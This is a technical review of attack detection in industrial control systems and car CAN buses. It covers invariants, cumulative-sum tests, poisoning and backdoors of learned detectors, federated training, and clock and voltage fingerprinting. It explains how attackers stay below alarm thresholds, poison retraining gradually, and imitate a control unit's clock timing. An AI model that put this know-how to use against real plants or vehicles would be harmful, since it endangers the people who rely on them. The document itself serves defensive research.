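An invariant is a rule that physics or the control logic imposes on a plant. The mass balance is a physical invariant, while the rule that the inlet valve is closed whenever the tank is above its high mark comes from the control logic. Engineers can write invariants by hand, or software can look for them in old records, as Feng and colleagues' detector does.

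Engineers usually know why their rules hold, but a large plant has too many signals for them to list every relation. Urbina and colleagues recorded the traffic of a US water utility with more than 100 controllers and found 4,310 pairs of signals with a highly significant correlation. A program can collect many such relations, but some will be coincidences that stop holding when the season or operating schedule changes.

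Many rules have the form "if A, then B" and check nothing until A happens. A constant reading could therefore bring the learned rules' recall almost to zero. In the false data no pump started and no valve moved, so the rules about such events never applied. Erba and Tippenhauer found a similar gap for actuator states that had never occurred in training. No rule covered those states, so none could fail, and recall dropped to 0.05. An operator could easily close this second gap by treating any unknown state as an alarm.

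An attacker can also falsify every reading that a rule uses. In the tank example, the frozen level violates the mass balance as long as the inflow meter reports 60 cubic meters an hour. If the attacker changes that figure to 30, the balance predicts no change in level and the frozen reading fits. Similarly, in the three-bus power grid, false values on two meters satisfied the one equation that linked them. The falsified inflow would still differ from the true reading of a flow meter farther up the same pipe. Rules therefore protect best when each reading appears in several of them and the attacker cannot falsify all the other readings.

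The recall of the learned-rules detector fell to about 0.01 when the attacker falsified only 4 of BATADAL's 43 readings, with either a constant or a replay. The autoencoders performed much better against partial replay.

Some processes also need different physical models. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tests physical balances on several industrial datasets and deliberately includes the HAI benchmark as a counterexample, because linear mass balances do not apply to the benchmark's heating loops.

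### Small errors that add up

A mass balance needs some tolerance because no meter is exact. If the inflow meter in the tank example is off by 1%, its reading is wrong by 0.6 cubic meters an hour, and the predicted level drifts by 1 millimeter a minute. The tolerance has to be at least that large to avoid an alarm every time this happens.

An attacker can then under-report the rise by 1 millimeter each minute. No single step exceeds the tolerance, but after ten hours the true level is 60 centimeters above the reported one.

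A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, limits this kind of drift by adding up the residuals. Urbina and colleagues write it as

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

Here S is the running total, r is the latest residual and δ is an allowance for normal error. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose δ is 1 millimeter and τ is 20 millimeters. A residual of 3 millimeters every minute adds 2 millimeters per minute to S, so the alarm comes in the eleventh minute. A test that compares each residual separately with a limit of 5 millimeters would never raise an alarm.

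Over ten hours, the separate test permits a hidden error of 600 × 5 millimeters, or 3 meters. The cumulative test permits 600 × 1 millimeter plus the 20 millimeters of the threshold, or 62 centimeters. In the long run the allowance matters far more than the threshold, because an attacker can use up the threshold only once. But the engineer can't reduce the allowance to zero, because ordinary meter errors would then push the total up until it set off an alarm.

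### Rating a detector by the damage that stays hidden

Urbina and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays just below the threshold. Recall can't be used to compare detectors against this attacker, because it is zero for all of them. Urbina and colleagues instead propose measuring how far the attacker can push the plant per unit of time without setting off an alarm, and plotting that against the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less undetected damage than another at the same rate of false alarms.

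They applied this measure to a tank in the SWaT plant that would overflow if the true level rose 30 centimeters above the reported one. When they tested each residual separately, only very strict thresholds prevented an overflow, and those caused many false alarms. With a cumulative-sum test, a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, which is still more than eight a day, was enough to prevent one. The attacks lasted only 40 minutes on average, and a longer attack could have built up a larger error.

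Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed tested each residual separately. The cumulative test allowed less hidden damage in all their settings, except at extremely strict thresholds in one simulation. In a simulated power grid, models that took the control commands into account allowed hidden frequency errors only about a tenth as large as those allowed by models that used past readings alone. At the US water utility, a model that linked two closely related signals restricted an undetected attacker more than separate models did, provided that only one of the signals was false.

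False readings were also easier to hide than false commands to actuators, because an attacker can choose a false reading exactly but can only estimate how the plant will respond to a false command. An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can drive the plant into any state while keeping the residuals at zero, so the measure gives no limit on the damage in that case.

In 2026, Chebolu and colleagues developed a related measure, the minimum evidence of tampering that a falsification must expose to the detector per unit of harm. In their tests on a hydraulic rig, with the same detector and the same two falsified sensors, altering the assessment of the cooler would produce about 450 times as much evidence as an equally large change in the assessment of the accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure. A single figure for the whole detector would hide this difference, so an operator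 first has to decide which kinds of damage matter most.

By the same measure, adding an independent check can never reduce the evidence that a given falsification produces, and it may reveal falsifications that were previously invisible. In another test, which predicted crop yields from five data sources, an attacker could cause harm invisibly with six of the 31 possible combinations of sources. Checking the fertilizer figures directly left two such combinations, and checking the acreage as well left none.

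### Attackers trained by trial and error

Urbina and colleagues calculated their attacks from a model of the plant. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, so their program learned by trial and error how to do damage without raising alarms. They tested it on an industrial control testbed that mixes liquids, aiming to gradually lower the product's quality and wear out the equipment.

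Five neural-network detectors lost between 17% and 28% of their recall when the attacker knew nothing about them. The loss rose to between 29% and 69% when the attacker had partial knowledge, and to as much as 99.95% with full knowledge. The 17% to 28% range is the most relevant to a plant that keeps its detector secret.

Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors based on invariants or on physical side effects of the equipment, so it is unknown how much damage an attack could have done without being detected by a mass balance with a cumulative-sum test. They expect such attacks to work best in blending, dosing and filtration, where normal variation can mask small delays, and to be harder to carry out in fast motion control and safety systems. They also trained the detectors on examples produced by the trained attacker, which made the detectors more robust.

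### What the benchmarks leave out

Simple signals worked so well partly because the detectors' designers had hardly any examples of them to test against. Erba's dissertation lists the attacks in the BATADAL, SWaT and WADI datasets, and none of the three contained a complete replay, a shuffled replay or readings frozen on their way to the detector. Erba and Tippenhauer recommend adding such signals to the datasets, which seems an easy improvement.

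According to *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026), researchers still evaluate industrial detectors mostly on a few public datasets and with overall scores such as recall and F1. An overall score can depend heavily on one attack. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* divides the attacks in SWaT into 35 segments, one of which lasts ten hours. The attacks last about 15 hours in total, so a detector that caught only the longest segment would have a recall of about two-thirds even though it missed the other 34.

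The normal data also cause problems. Like Zizzo and colleagues, the same paper leaves out drifting chemical sensors, whose baseline shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. A detector that used them could raise alarms throughout the attack days from the drift alone, and some of those alarms would count as successes. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the metric, the tuning and how researchers split the data.

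Detectors that learn from examples of attacks can also miss types of attack that were not in their training data. The usual tests hide this weakness because researchers often choose the test records at random, so the detector has usually trained on the same types of attack that appear in the test. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three such industrial detectors on types that were missing from their training data. All three had scored well on the usual metrics, but they largely failed to detect the new attacks. They had learned to recognize particular attacks rather than departures from normal operation, so their high scores are little evidence of how they would handle a new type of false signal.

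## Detectors retrained on falsified data

The detectors in the water tests learned from a fixed set of normal records. That is enough for a benchmark, but in a working plant, pumps wear out, sensors drift, and water demand shifts with new housing and the seasons. A detector trained on last year's data raises more and more false alarms, so its operators retrain it on recent readings. If an attacker has falsified some of those readings, the detector learns to accept them as normal, which researchers call poisoning.

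### How a false reading becomes normal

Drift can quickly ruin a detector. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on two datasets recorded at the same testbed at different times. A detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until the researchers retrained it.

Suppose the level in a tank is normally 3.00 meters at a certain hour, and the detector raises an alarm if the reported level is more than 10 centimeters off. An attacker makes the sensor report 8 centimeters too much for a month. This raises no alarm, so the month's readings go into the training data, and the retrained detector predicts 3.08 meters. The attacker can then add another 8 centimeters. If this is repeated every month, the error after six months is 48 centimeters, but the residual (the difference between the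 reported and predicted levels) has never exceeded 8 centimeters. A cumulative-sum test would force the attacker to raise the readings more slowly, but each retraining would also bring the residuals in that test back toward zero.

Keeping old records in the training data slows this down. If the new month makes up a quarter of the data, a model that averages all the records moves by 2 centimeters instead of 8. But it also follows a genuine change only a quarter as fast, so false alarms last longer.

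### The same attacks, with opposite results

The first study of the problem, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), had reassuring results. It tested whether an attacker could poison an autoencoder so that it would miss ten attacks recorded at the SWaT testbed. The attacker controls one sensor, whose false readings reach both the PLC and the detector, but can't get into the network behind the PLC. The attacker also knows everything about the detector, including when it will be retrained. Readings that set off an alarm are never added to the training data, so the poisoned readings must not set one off.

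Poisoning could not hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. Most used readings far outside the training data, and one false tank level reached 1.81 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. Kravchik and Shabtai then scaled the attacks down and got four past the detector, one of which was now so small that it needed no poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model blocked the three that needed poisoning, and halving the alarm threshold blocked the fourth. They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate.

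A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported success with seven of the same attacks, all of which falsify a tank level so that the tank overflows or runs dry. The attacker again controlled one sensor and had full knowledge of the detector. When the autoencoder processed only two time steps at once, one poisoning method hid all seven attacks after one to 11 stretches of false readings. When it processed 10 to 30 time steps, the method hid six of the seven and needed up to 39 stretches. The researchers retrained the detector after each stretch, so 39 stretches would take about nine months in a plant that retrains once a week.

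Both studies tested two of the attacks against an autoencoder that monitored the same four signals. Poisoning failed in the 2020 study even when the false reading was off by only a quarter of the sensor's normal range, but it succeeded in the 2021 study with an error as large as the whole range.

The most likely reason is that the attacks weren't the same. The later study needed both the false readings and the true ones they replaced, but the SWaT recordings contain only the false ones, so its researchers re-created the attacks by altering normal training data. This kept the attacks closer to the data the detector had been trained on. When Tim Walita and colleagues later tried to reproduce the poisoning on BATADAL, they couldn't match the published performance, and they also suspected that the artificial attack data was the cause.

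The later study shows that poisoning is possible, but it isn't good evidence of how often poisoning would work on a real attack. Both studies used small models of two to four signals. A detector that monitors fifty sensors might be much harder to poison through one of them, as the 2020 result with extra signals suggests.

Kravchik and colleagues still found the detectors fairly robust in one respect, the amount of false data needed to hide a large attack. In tests on artificial wave signals, this was often several times the amount of original training data, and in one case it was 85 stretches when the training set was the size of ten. Over such a long period, ordinary drift might undo the poisoning or an operator might notice something.

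They also measured three defenses:

- A lower alarm threshold made the attacker use more false data and stopped some attacks completely. On SWaT, the researchers could reduce the threshold to a quarter of the value used in most tests without causing false alarms. A plant with noisier sensors would have less room for this.
- A longer input window usually had a similar effect. It lowered the detector's F1 score on all SWaT attacks from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
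- Two detectors with different windows, either of which could raise the alarm, were harder to poison than one. On the artificial signals, hiding one attack took eight stretches of false data against one detector and five against the other, but 62 against both together.

### A simulated plant that reacts

Altering stored data does not show how the plant would react. When a controller acts on a false reading, other readings change too, and those changes may set off the alarm the attacker is trying to avoid. In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a running simulation of a chemical plant, in which the attacker aimed to force a safety shutdown.

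All four attempted attacks succeeded, after 4 to 11 stretches of false readings. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. With poisoning, it raised none in three of the attacks, and in the fourth the alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The attacker had to prepare extensively, with a simulator of the plant, many trial runs, and separate models to predict how the other readings would respond and whether the plant would shut down too early. The more sophisticated of the two poisoning methods was too unpredictable to use. An intruder with only one sensor and some old readings is far from able to carry out this attack.

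The false data were also tailored to one detector. When data calculated for an autoencoder were tried on a convolutional network, they reduced the residuals but did not hide the attack in any of the 70 test configurations. Keeping a detector's design secret therefore gives a plant some protection from poisoning, although secrecy did not protect against concealment in Erba's tests.

### Backdoors

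Poisoning of this kind makes the detector miss a particular attack, which the attacker has to plan in detail. A backdoor is more flexible. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, and the detector learns to treat almost any readings that contain it as normal.

In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) tested planting patterns in the training data of an autoencoder, using BATADAL data. The patterns were mainly combinations of pump and valve states that never occur in normal operation. An insider or a contractor who builds the model has to plant the pattern before training. In these tests, it affected 2% to 20% of the training records. During the attack, someone also has to alter the pump and valve states that the SCADA system reports to the detector.

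The best backdoor variant reduced the detector's average recall on the 14 BATADAL attacks from 0.58 to 0.19. The detector missed two attacks completely but still caught more than 80% of two others. The paper's other main figure, a fall of 0.477, comes from a separate test set of attack records that the researchers compiled themselves, where recall was 0.999 for unconcealed anomalies and averaged 0.522 with the backdoor. An attacker limited to the pumps and valves of one PLC was much less successful, and the detector's average recall on the 14 attacks was 0.52.

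The best variant of the backdoor reduced recall from 0.597 to 0.465 on the original test data, which did not contain the pattern. Walita and colleagues say that the backdoor does not dramatically affect ordinary detection, but that seems too generous. A buyer who knew what score to expect and tested the detector on known attacks before accepting it could well notice the drop.

They also argue that poisoning doesn't carry over reliably to attacks other than the one it was made for. But in their own test of the 2021 method, a detector poisoned to miss one SWaT attack also missed another in 26 of 42 combinations.

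Walita and colleagues discuss several countermeasures from image recognition but test none. A much simpler check might work. The twelve pumps and valves have 4,096 possible combinations of states, and only 88 of these occurred in the training data. A rule that raises an alarm for any other combination would catch every pattern of this type, provided that the list of 88 comes from records the attacker hasn't altered. The rule would also raise a false alarm whenever operators run the pumps in a new combination, for example during repairs.

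According to *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an attacker could also use a backdoor to cause false alarms or make the software identify the wrong component as faulty, which would send the repair crew to the wrong place.

### Attack records in the archive

Training data can be contaminated by accident, for example when someone exports a week of archived records without noticing that an attack took place that week. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measures the effect of such contamination by mixing SWaT attack records into the normal training data of eleven detectors, in amounts equal to 1–10% of the clean data.

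| Detector | F1 score with clean training data | Largest fall in any test |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (compares each reading with its nearest neighbors) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (a linear model) | 0.813 | 0.045 |

Contamination of 1% halved the LSTM autoencoder's score, from 0.881 to 0.440. Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbors were affected most, probably because a few attack records in the training data give every similar attack a close neighbor. The linear model summarizes the data as a whole, so a few bad records hardly change it. Its F1 score is about 0.07 lower than the LSTM autoencoder's when the data are clean, which looks like a reasonable trade-off for a plant whose operators can't be sure that its archived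 data are sound. However, the attack records weren't designed with any particular detector in mind, and an attacker who knew that the plant used a linear model might do more damage.

### Detectors trained jointly across sites

A single plant has little data, so some researchers want plants to train a shared detector. In federated learning, each plant trains the model on its own readings and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. This keeps the readings private but also prevents the server from checking them.

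*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* tests what happens when three of ten plants train on recorded attacks labeled as normal. When the server simply averaged the updates, the shared detector's recall on the targeted attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points. Its overall F1 score did not fall, because the targeted attacks made up so little of the test data, so an operator who monitored only that score would have missed the problem.

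The usual defenses look for updates that differ from the rest. One of them, Krum, uses only the update closest to its neighbors. It rejected every poisoned update, but recall still fell by 9.2 points, probably because it also discarded most of the honest plants' updates.

The paper's own defense instead checks the training data against invariants, which are rules that software has found to hold in clean records. A plant may contribute only if no more than 1% of its records break these rules. With nine rules, this check prevented 78% of the loss of recall (95% confidence interval 57–97%) and rejected no honest plants. To keep its readings private, each plant can send a cryptographic proof that a sample of its records satisfies the rules. The proof takes 12 seconds to compute and is smaller than a kilobyte.

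The rules cover only what the plant's meters can show. Recorded attacks that broke no rule passed the check, and the nine rules detected only 20 of the 35 SWaT attacks. A compromised plant could also submit genuine records for the check and train on others, because the proof doesn't establish that the update came from the checked records. The ten "plants" were ten segments of one week's recording at a single testbed, so the absence of false rejections is weak evidence that the check would accept genuine data from plants with different equipment, or from a plant that has just replaced a pump.

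### What the defenses cost when the plant changes

An operator can keep a fixed set of trusted records, but using them only to set alarm thresholds may not be enough. In the test with attack records in the archive, the researchers set every alarm threshold on clean, labeled data, and the LSTM autoencoder still lost half its score. The trusted records would have been more useful for testing the new model before it went into service, since a drop that large is hard to miss.

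A test of a retrained detector against trusted records has to include attacks. Kravchik and colleagues counted a poisoning as successful only if the detector raised no false alarms on normal data, so a test using only normal records would have missed it. The test also has to report results for each attack separately, because the F1 score in the federated test did not change. If the plant is rebuilt or its demand shifts, the trusted records no longer match its normal operation, and a good new model may fail the test. Someone then has to record a new set while it is still unclear what normal operation looks like.

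Comparing the old and new models on current data avoids that problem but creates another. The readings that the old model flags and the new one accepts would include the hidden attack if the data was poisoned, but they would include nearly all readings after a genuine change. None of these studies measured how well such a comparison works.

Limiting how far the model may move in one update slows an attack. In the tank example, a limit of 2 centimeters a month would stretch the 48-centimeter falsification from six months to two years. But if the operator deliberately raises the normal level by 30 centimeters, the detector needs 10 months to bring the residual back within its 10-centimeter tolerance and 15 months to catch up fully. In the federated test, limiting the size of each plant's update reduced the loss of recall to between 2.7 and 6.5 points, depending on the type of false data, compared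 with 6.0 to 8.6 for plain averaging. The gain was modest because the limit shortens a harmful update without changing its direction.

Human approval could solve the problem of the raised tank level, since an engineer would know about the decision and could lift the limit. The engineer might find poisoning harder to recognize, because the attacker chooses false readings that look like slow drift and the engineer sees the same readings as the detector. Approval is probably most useful when it requires a reason from outside the data, such as a work order or a recent calibration. Until approval arrives, the plant keeps using the old model, which raises a growing number of false alarms. Again, these studies report no measurements.

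Records of where the training data came from, and whether anyone has altered it since, don't depend on how the plant behaves, so a new pump or a dry summer doesn't cause false rejections. Such records would make it harder for an insider to add data to the archive unnoticed, as the backdoor requires. They would not have stopped the poisoning in Kravchik's studies, where the false readings came from the sensor itself and the archive stored them correctly.

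## The CAN bus: messages that imitate a legitimate control unit

Any control unit on a car's shared CAN bus can send a message that looks as if it came from another. So, unlike in a water plant, an attacker can often falsify a reading without controlling anything the reading passes through.

### A shared line without sender addresses

Bosch developed CAN in the 1980s for vehicles with no outside connections. A message consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier gives the message's subject, such as wheel speeds or coolant temperature, and its priority. If two units start sending at the same time, the message with the lower identifier goes first and the other unit tries again. Every unit receives every message and uses the ones it needs. No field names the sender, and the checksum detects transmission errors but not deliberate forgeries.

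The system works because the manufacturer decides in advance which unit sends which identifier, and because most messages go out at fixed intervals. In *Cloaking the Clock*, Sagong, Ying and colleagues (2017) counted 89 identifiers and at least 2,500 messages a second on a converted Chevrolet Camaro with 18 original control units. A detector connected at one point can read all of this traffic, but understanding it is harder because manufacturers rarely publish which bits stand for which signal.

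Suppose the brake control unit broadcasts the wheel speeds 50 times a second. If an attacker in another unit adds false wheel speeds at the same rate, a detector counts 100 messages a second. If the attacker silences the brake unit instead, the detector counts none. Both changes are easy to detect. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the brake unit and sends false wheel speeds in its place at the usual rate, so the count stays at 50. The attacker must control one unit well enough to send the false messages, but only has to be able to silence the brake unit.

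In 2015, two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. According to *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016), the researchers couldn't control the brakes by adding messages, because the car then switched off the safety system they were using, but that system stayed on during a masquerade.

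### What a detector can check

Timing detectors need little computing power and catch added or missing messages, but they miss a masquerade that carefully keeps the normal message timing. Detecting one requires checking the content of the messages or the physical traits of the sender.

Payload detectors check the content of messages, and many predict each signal from its recent values, as the LSTM networks in the water tests did. A speed that jumps from 50 to 120 kilometers an hour within 20 milliseconds produces a large residual. A gradual change may not, and a replay of earlier driving may produce one only where the recording starts and stops.

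Other detectors check relations between signals, the vehicle's version of spatial consistency. Suppose a car's tires have a circumference of 2 meters and its engine turns four times for each turn of the wheels in the current gear. At 72 kilometers an hour, or 20 meters a second, the wheels turn ten times a second and the engine runs at 2,400 revolutions a minute. If a false message gives the speed as 36 kilometers an hour, the detector expects an engine speed of 1,200 revolutions a minute, which is 1,200 below the actual reading. That difference is the residual. The relation also fails during gear changes and when the wheels spin on ice, so the detector has to allow for both. Cho and Shin mention earlier detectors that tested correlations between sensors, and one that checked brake readings against a model of tire friction.

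An attacker can make the signals agree by falsifying the engine speed too. But another unit normally sends that signal, so the attacker has to silence that unit as well. Each further relation between signals can add another unit that the attacker has to silence.

None of these detectors identifies the sender. Cho and Shin proposed identifying it by a fingerprint, a physical trait that distinguishes one control unit from the others.

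### Clock fingerprints and their imitation

Each control unit times its messages with its own quartz crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same speed. The difference in speed, called clock skew, is measured in parts per million. If a unit's clock runs 100 parts per million slow, a message due every 100 milliseconds comes 10 microseconds later each time. Ordinary delays on the bus can hide a shift that small, but after 1,000 messages the shifts add up to 10 milliseconds.

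Cho and Shin's detector measures when messages arrive, adds up the timing offsets and tracks the slope of the total. When a different unit takes over the messages, the slope changes and a cumulative-sum test raises an alarm. As a second check, the detector compares pairs of messages that one unit sends in succession, because their delays should rise and fall together. Cho and Shin tested it on a prototype bus and three real vehicles, where it caught a wide range of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.055%. It could also help identify the unit that had sent the false messages.

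A year later, Sagong and colleagues found a basic weakness in the detector. It measures only when messages arrive, and software in the sending unit decides when to send them, so an attacker who can't change the crystal can still imitate its timing. In their hardware trials on a prototype and on the Camaro, false messages with imitated timing never set off the clock-skew alarm. The check on message pairs was also vulnerable, because the correlation between imitated and genuine messages in the car was above 0.9, enough to pass a typical alarm threshold of 0.8.

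The conditions favored the attacker somewhat. The car was parked, the detectors processed recorded arrival times, and the researchers assumed that the first false message arrived exactly when the genuine one was due.

They also built a better detector. For one message from a Toyota, the original method's estimate of the skew fell from about 273 to 151 parts per million when the researchers processed the messages in batches of 30 instead of 20. The skew is a property of a crystal, so it can't depend on the batch size. The original method added up the absolute values of the offsets, so random delays probably accumulated instead of canceling out. The new version keeps the signs, and its estimates hardly changed with the batch size.

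The new version also accepted a much narrower range of timing errors from an attacker. On the Camaro, for a message sent every 100 milliseconds, the original detector's range was about 2 milliseconds wide. The new detector's range was about 10 microseconds wide after 40 seconds of false messages and 3 microseconds after two minutes. The range can't shrink to zero because a crystal's speed changes as the unit warms up. An attacker with accurate timing still evaded detection, so the improvement mainly raises the level of skill and equipment an attacker needs.

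The follow-up *Shape of the Cloak* (2018) gives formal models that predict how likely imitation is to succeed on a given bus and detector. A manufacturer could use these to compare detectors before installing one. Researchers have continued to develop clock fingerprinting systems such as *ClockIDS*, which builds a fingerprint for each control unit and uses it to identify the source of an attack. Sagong's objection applies to any such system that relies on arrival times alone.

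### Voltage fingerprints

Voltage is harder to imitate, because it depends on the sending unit's electronics more than on its software. When a unit sends a bit, it drives the two wires of the bus to certain voltages, and small variations in components make each unit's signal slightly different. A detector that samples the signal can learn to tell the units apart. Faster sampling generally improves accuracy, but it produces more data than a small automotive computer can easily process.

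Voltages change with temperature and battery state, so the detector has to update its fingerprints, which makes it vulnerable to the poisoning described in the previous section. Bhatia and colleagues showed in 2021 that two compromised units working together could distort the voltages recorded for a third unit while the detector was retraining, and then impersonate that unit. As a defense, they proposed that each unit use its own variation of the message format during retraining, which prevents the attackers from corrupting the fingerprints.

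Other researchers have built detectors that adapt to temperature, or that use a signal's travel time to locate the sender on the cable. An attacker who has taken over the radio's software cannot use it to move the radio to the brake unit's position.

However, a fingerprint shows only which unit sent a message. If the malware runs in the brake unit itself, the clock, the voltage and the position are all genuine.

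### The ROAD dataset

Researchers need recordings of attacks to compare detectors, but many public CAN datasets contain only short drives and a few simple attacks. The ROAD dataset (Real ORNL Automotive Dynamometer) is more varied. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the US recorded it from a real car running on rollers. It contains more than 3.5 hours of traffic, with 12 recordings of normal driving and 33 of attacks.

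Some of the attacks send random data. Others falsify a specific signal, either by adding messages or by masquerade. The 13 masquerade recordings cover five cases: false speeds for the four wheels, a maximum speedometer reading, a maximum coolant temperature, reverse lights falsely reported as on, and reverse lights falsely reported as off. The recordings come from one vehicle, and several of the false values are extreme. Pablo Moriano, who helped create ROAD, also coauthored both 2026 studies discussed below.

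### Payload detectors against altered attacks

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested six payload-checking neural networks on two other datasets. One contains more than two hours of city and highway driving in an Alfa Romeo Giulia, to which the researchers added five kinds of attack. The other contains attacks carried out on a real car, and the researchers used the two kinds that falsify a specific signal.

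Two of the networks are autoencoders. One processes a single message at a time, and the other, CANdito, reconstructs 40 messages together. The remaining four predict the next message from the previous 39. The researchers altered the false messages with three methods meant to lower the detector's error, and compared attackers who had different amounts of knowledge.

The table gives recall averaged over the seven kinds of attack. The figures for altered attacks are also averages over the three methods.

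| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker has only its training data | Attacker has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CANdito | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Four predictors | 0.69–0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.62–0.64 |

Having the training data helped the attacker very little. The most effective method lowered recall by 31 percentage points on average when the attacker knew the detector, and by about 10 points in the other two cases. Keeping the detector secret would therefore have protected it more than keeping its training data secret.

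CANdito withstood the alterations best, though Longari's group developed it. It was still poor at detecting one important attack. When the attacker replaced 25 messages with an earlier recording, without trying to fool the detector, CANdito's recall was only 0.36 and about half of its alarms were false. The single-message autoencoder caught almost none of these replays, because each replayed message is normal by itself.

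Some of the small differences in the table may be meaningless. In one attack, the four predictors' recall rose by 12 to 17 points with alterations too small to show at two decimal places. Changes that small shouldn't have that much effect, so the unaltered and altered tests may not have been fully comparable. In other cases, the alterations probably did make the attack easier to detect, as partial replay did in the water tests. For example, the single-message autoencoder began to detect a few replayed messages once they no longer matched real ones.

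### Does an altered message still do harm?

A message that evades the detector is useful to an attacker only if it still affects the car. Longari and colleagues compared the altered signals with the original attacks and found several examples in which the false signal had become almost identical to what the genuine unit would have sent, so the attack evaded the detector but no longer had any effect. In other examples, the altered signal still followed its intended course. The researchers didn't measure how often each outcome occurred, so the drop in recall is an upper limit on the attacker's gain, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

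The size of the alterations supports the same conclusion. In the random-data attack, the most effective method cut one predictor's recall from 0.89 to 0.29. But it changed the most altered signal in each message by an average of 79% of that signal's full range, leaving little of the original message.

The methods are also too slow for the bus, because they query a neural network repeatedly for each message and the bus carries thousands of messages a second. The researchers therefore tested whether an attacker could calculate false sequences in advance and wait for a suitable moment to send them. Of the 12 identifiers they studied, this worked well for two whose signals change slowly and often return to the same values. For the other ten, suitable moments were rare, and some sequences had none in the whole recording.

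All of this work used recorded traffic. In a moving car, other control units would react to the false messages and change what they send, which might expose the attack or help hide it.

### Missed attacks and false alarms on ROAD

*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, February 2026) compares a neural network with four detectors based on decision trees. All five classify a message from its data bytes alone, without the identifier or any earlier messages. Hossain and Moriano trained them on about 1.1 million messages from ROAD, with attacks labeled, and tested them on another 465,000.

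Before any alteration, the tree-based detectors missed about 11% of the false messages and the neural network missed 25%. The network raised false alarms on 0.09% of normal messages, compared with 0.21% for the trees. Both false-alarm rates are too high for a detector that checks every message. ROAD contains about 2,240 messages a second, so a car would produce about two false alarms a second with the network and nearly five with the trees.

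The researchers then changed each data byte by no more than 5, on a scale from 0 to 255. They calculated the changes using a neural network and tried the same altered messages on the tree-based detectors. When they altered normal messages, usually well under 1% set off a false alarm, and at most 1.8% did. Altering the false messages had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of false messages missed before and after the most effective alteration. Extra trees is a detector that combines many partly random decision trees.

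| Attack | Extra trees | Other three tree-based detectors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 31–51% | 2% → 4% |
| Speedometer at maximum | 3% → 19% | 3% → 45–53% | 25% → 21% |
| Reverse lights on | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93–95% | 11% → 46% |
| Reverse lights off | 43% → 99.7% | 43–44% → 95–99.7% | 63% → 86% |

Extra trees performs best overall, as Hossain and Moriano conclude, but their assessment of the neural network seems too harsh. They say it fails completely on the coolant attack. That result is based on six altered messages, and the network had already missed all 88 unaltered ones. In the other attacks, the alterations generally did less damage to the network than to most of the tree-based models.

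A message that falsely reports the reverse lights as off probably looks the same as a genuine message that reports them as off. A detector that examines one message by itself can't tell them apart, which would explain why all five detectors did so badly on this attack even before the alterations. They would need context, such as whether the car is in reverse gear.

Hossain and Moriano do not claim that the altered messages kept their physical meaning. The reverse lights use a single bit, and changing a byte by 5 can flip it. Some of the attacks counted as missed may therefore have been harmless messages. The experiment is good evidence that these detectors are fragile, but it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do.

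### A graph of who follows whom

*Phantom of the Masquerade* (Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed, 2026), published in November, describes a detector that uses some of that context. It divides the traffic into windows of 50 to 400 messages, which last between 21 and 178 milliseconds, and draws a graph of each window. Each message identifier is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that a message with the second identifier followed one with the first. Each node also includes the average and spread of its signals during the window. A small graph neural network then classifies the whole window as normal or an attack.

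The score in the table is the probability that the detector ranks a random attack window above a random normal one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Masquerade attack | Falsified messages per second | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False speeds for four wheels | 100 | 0.999 |
| Speedometer at maximum | 100 | 0.988 |
| Reverse lights off | 100 | 0.913 |
| Reverse lights on | 100 | 0.888 |
| Coolant temperature at maximum | 10 | 0.831 |

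Two factors explain these differences. The speedometer and the reverse lights share an identifier, but the speedometer attack changes the data much more. The coolant message is sent only ten times a second, so a 21-millisecond window has about a one-in-five chance of containing one, and a detector can't find an attack in a window with no false messages. Longer windows would help with such infrequent messages but would delay the alarm.

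The coolant score is also weaker than it looks. Attack windows made up only about 5% of the data in that test, and the average precision was 0.22, compared with 0.05 for guessing. At most thresholds, the majority of alarms would be false.

Ameen and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier graph-based method on the same window sizes, and theirs scored 0.13 to 0.36 higher on all five attacks. They also made the test stricter by separating training and test data before cutting them into windows. In the earlier study, overlapping windows could end up in both the training and test sets, which tends to inflate scores. At its slowest, the new detector processed 168 windows a second on a laptop, more than the roughly 45 that the most demanding setting requires.

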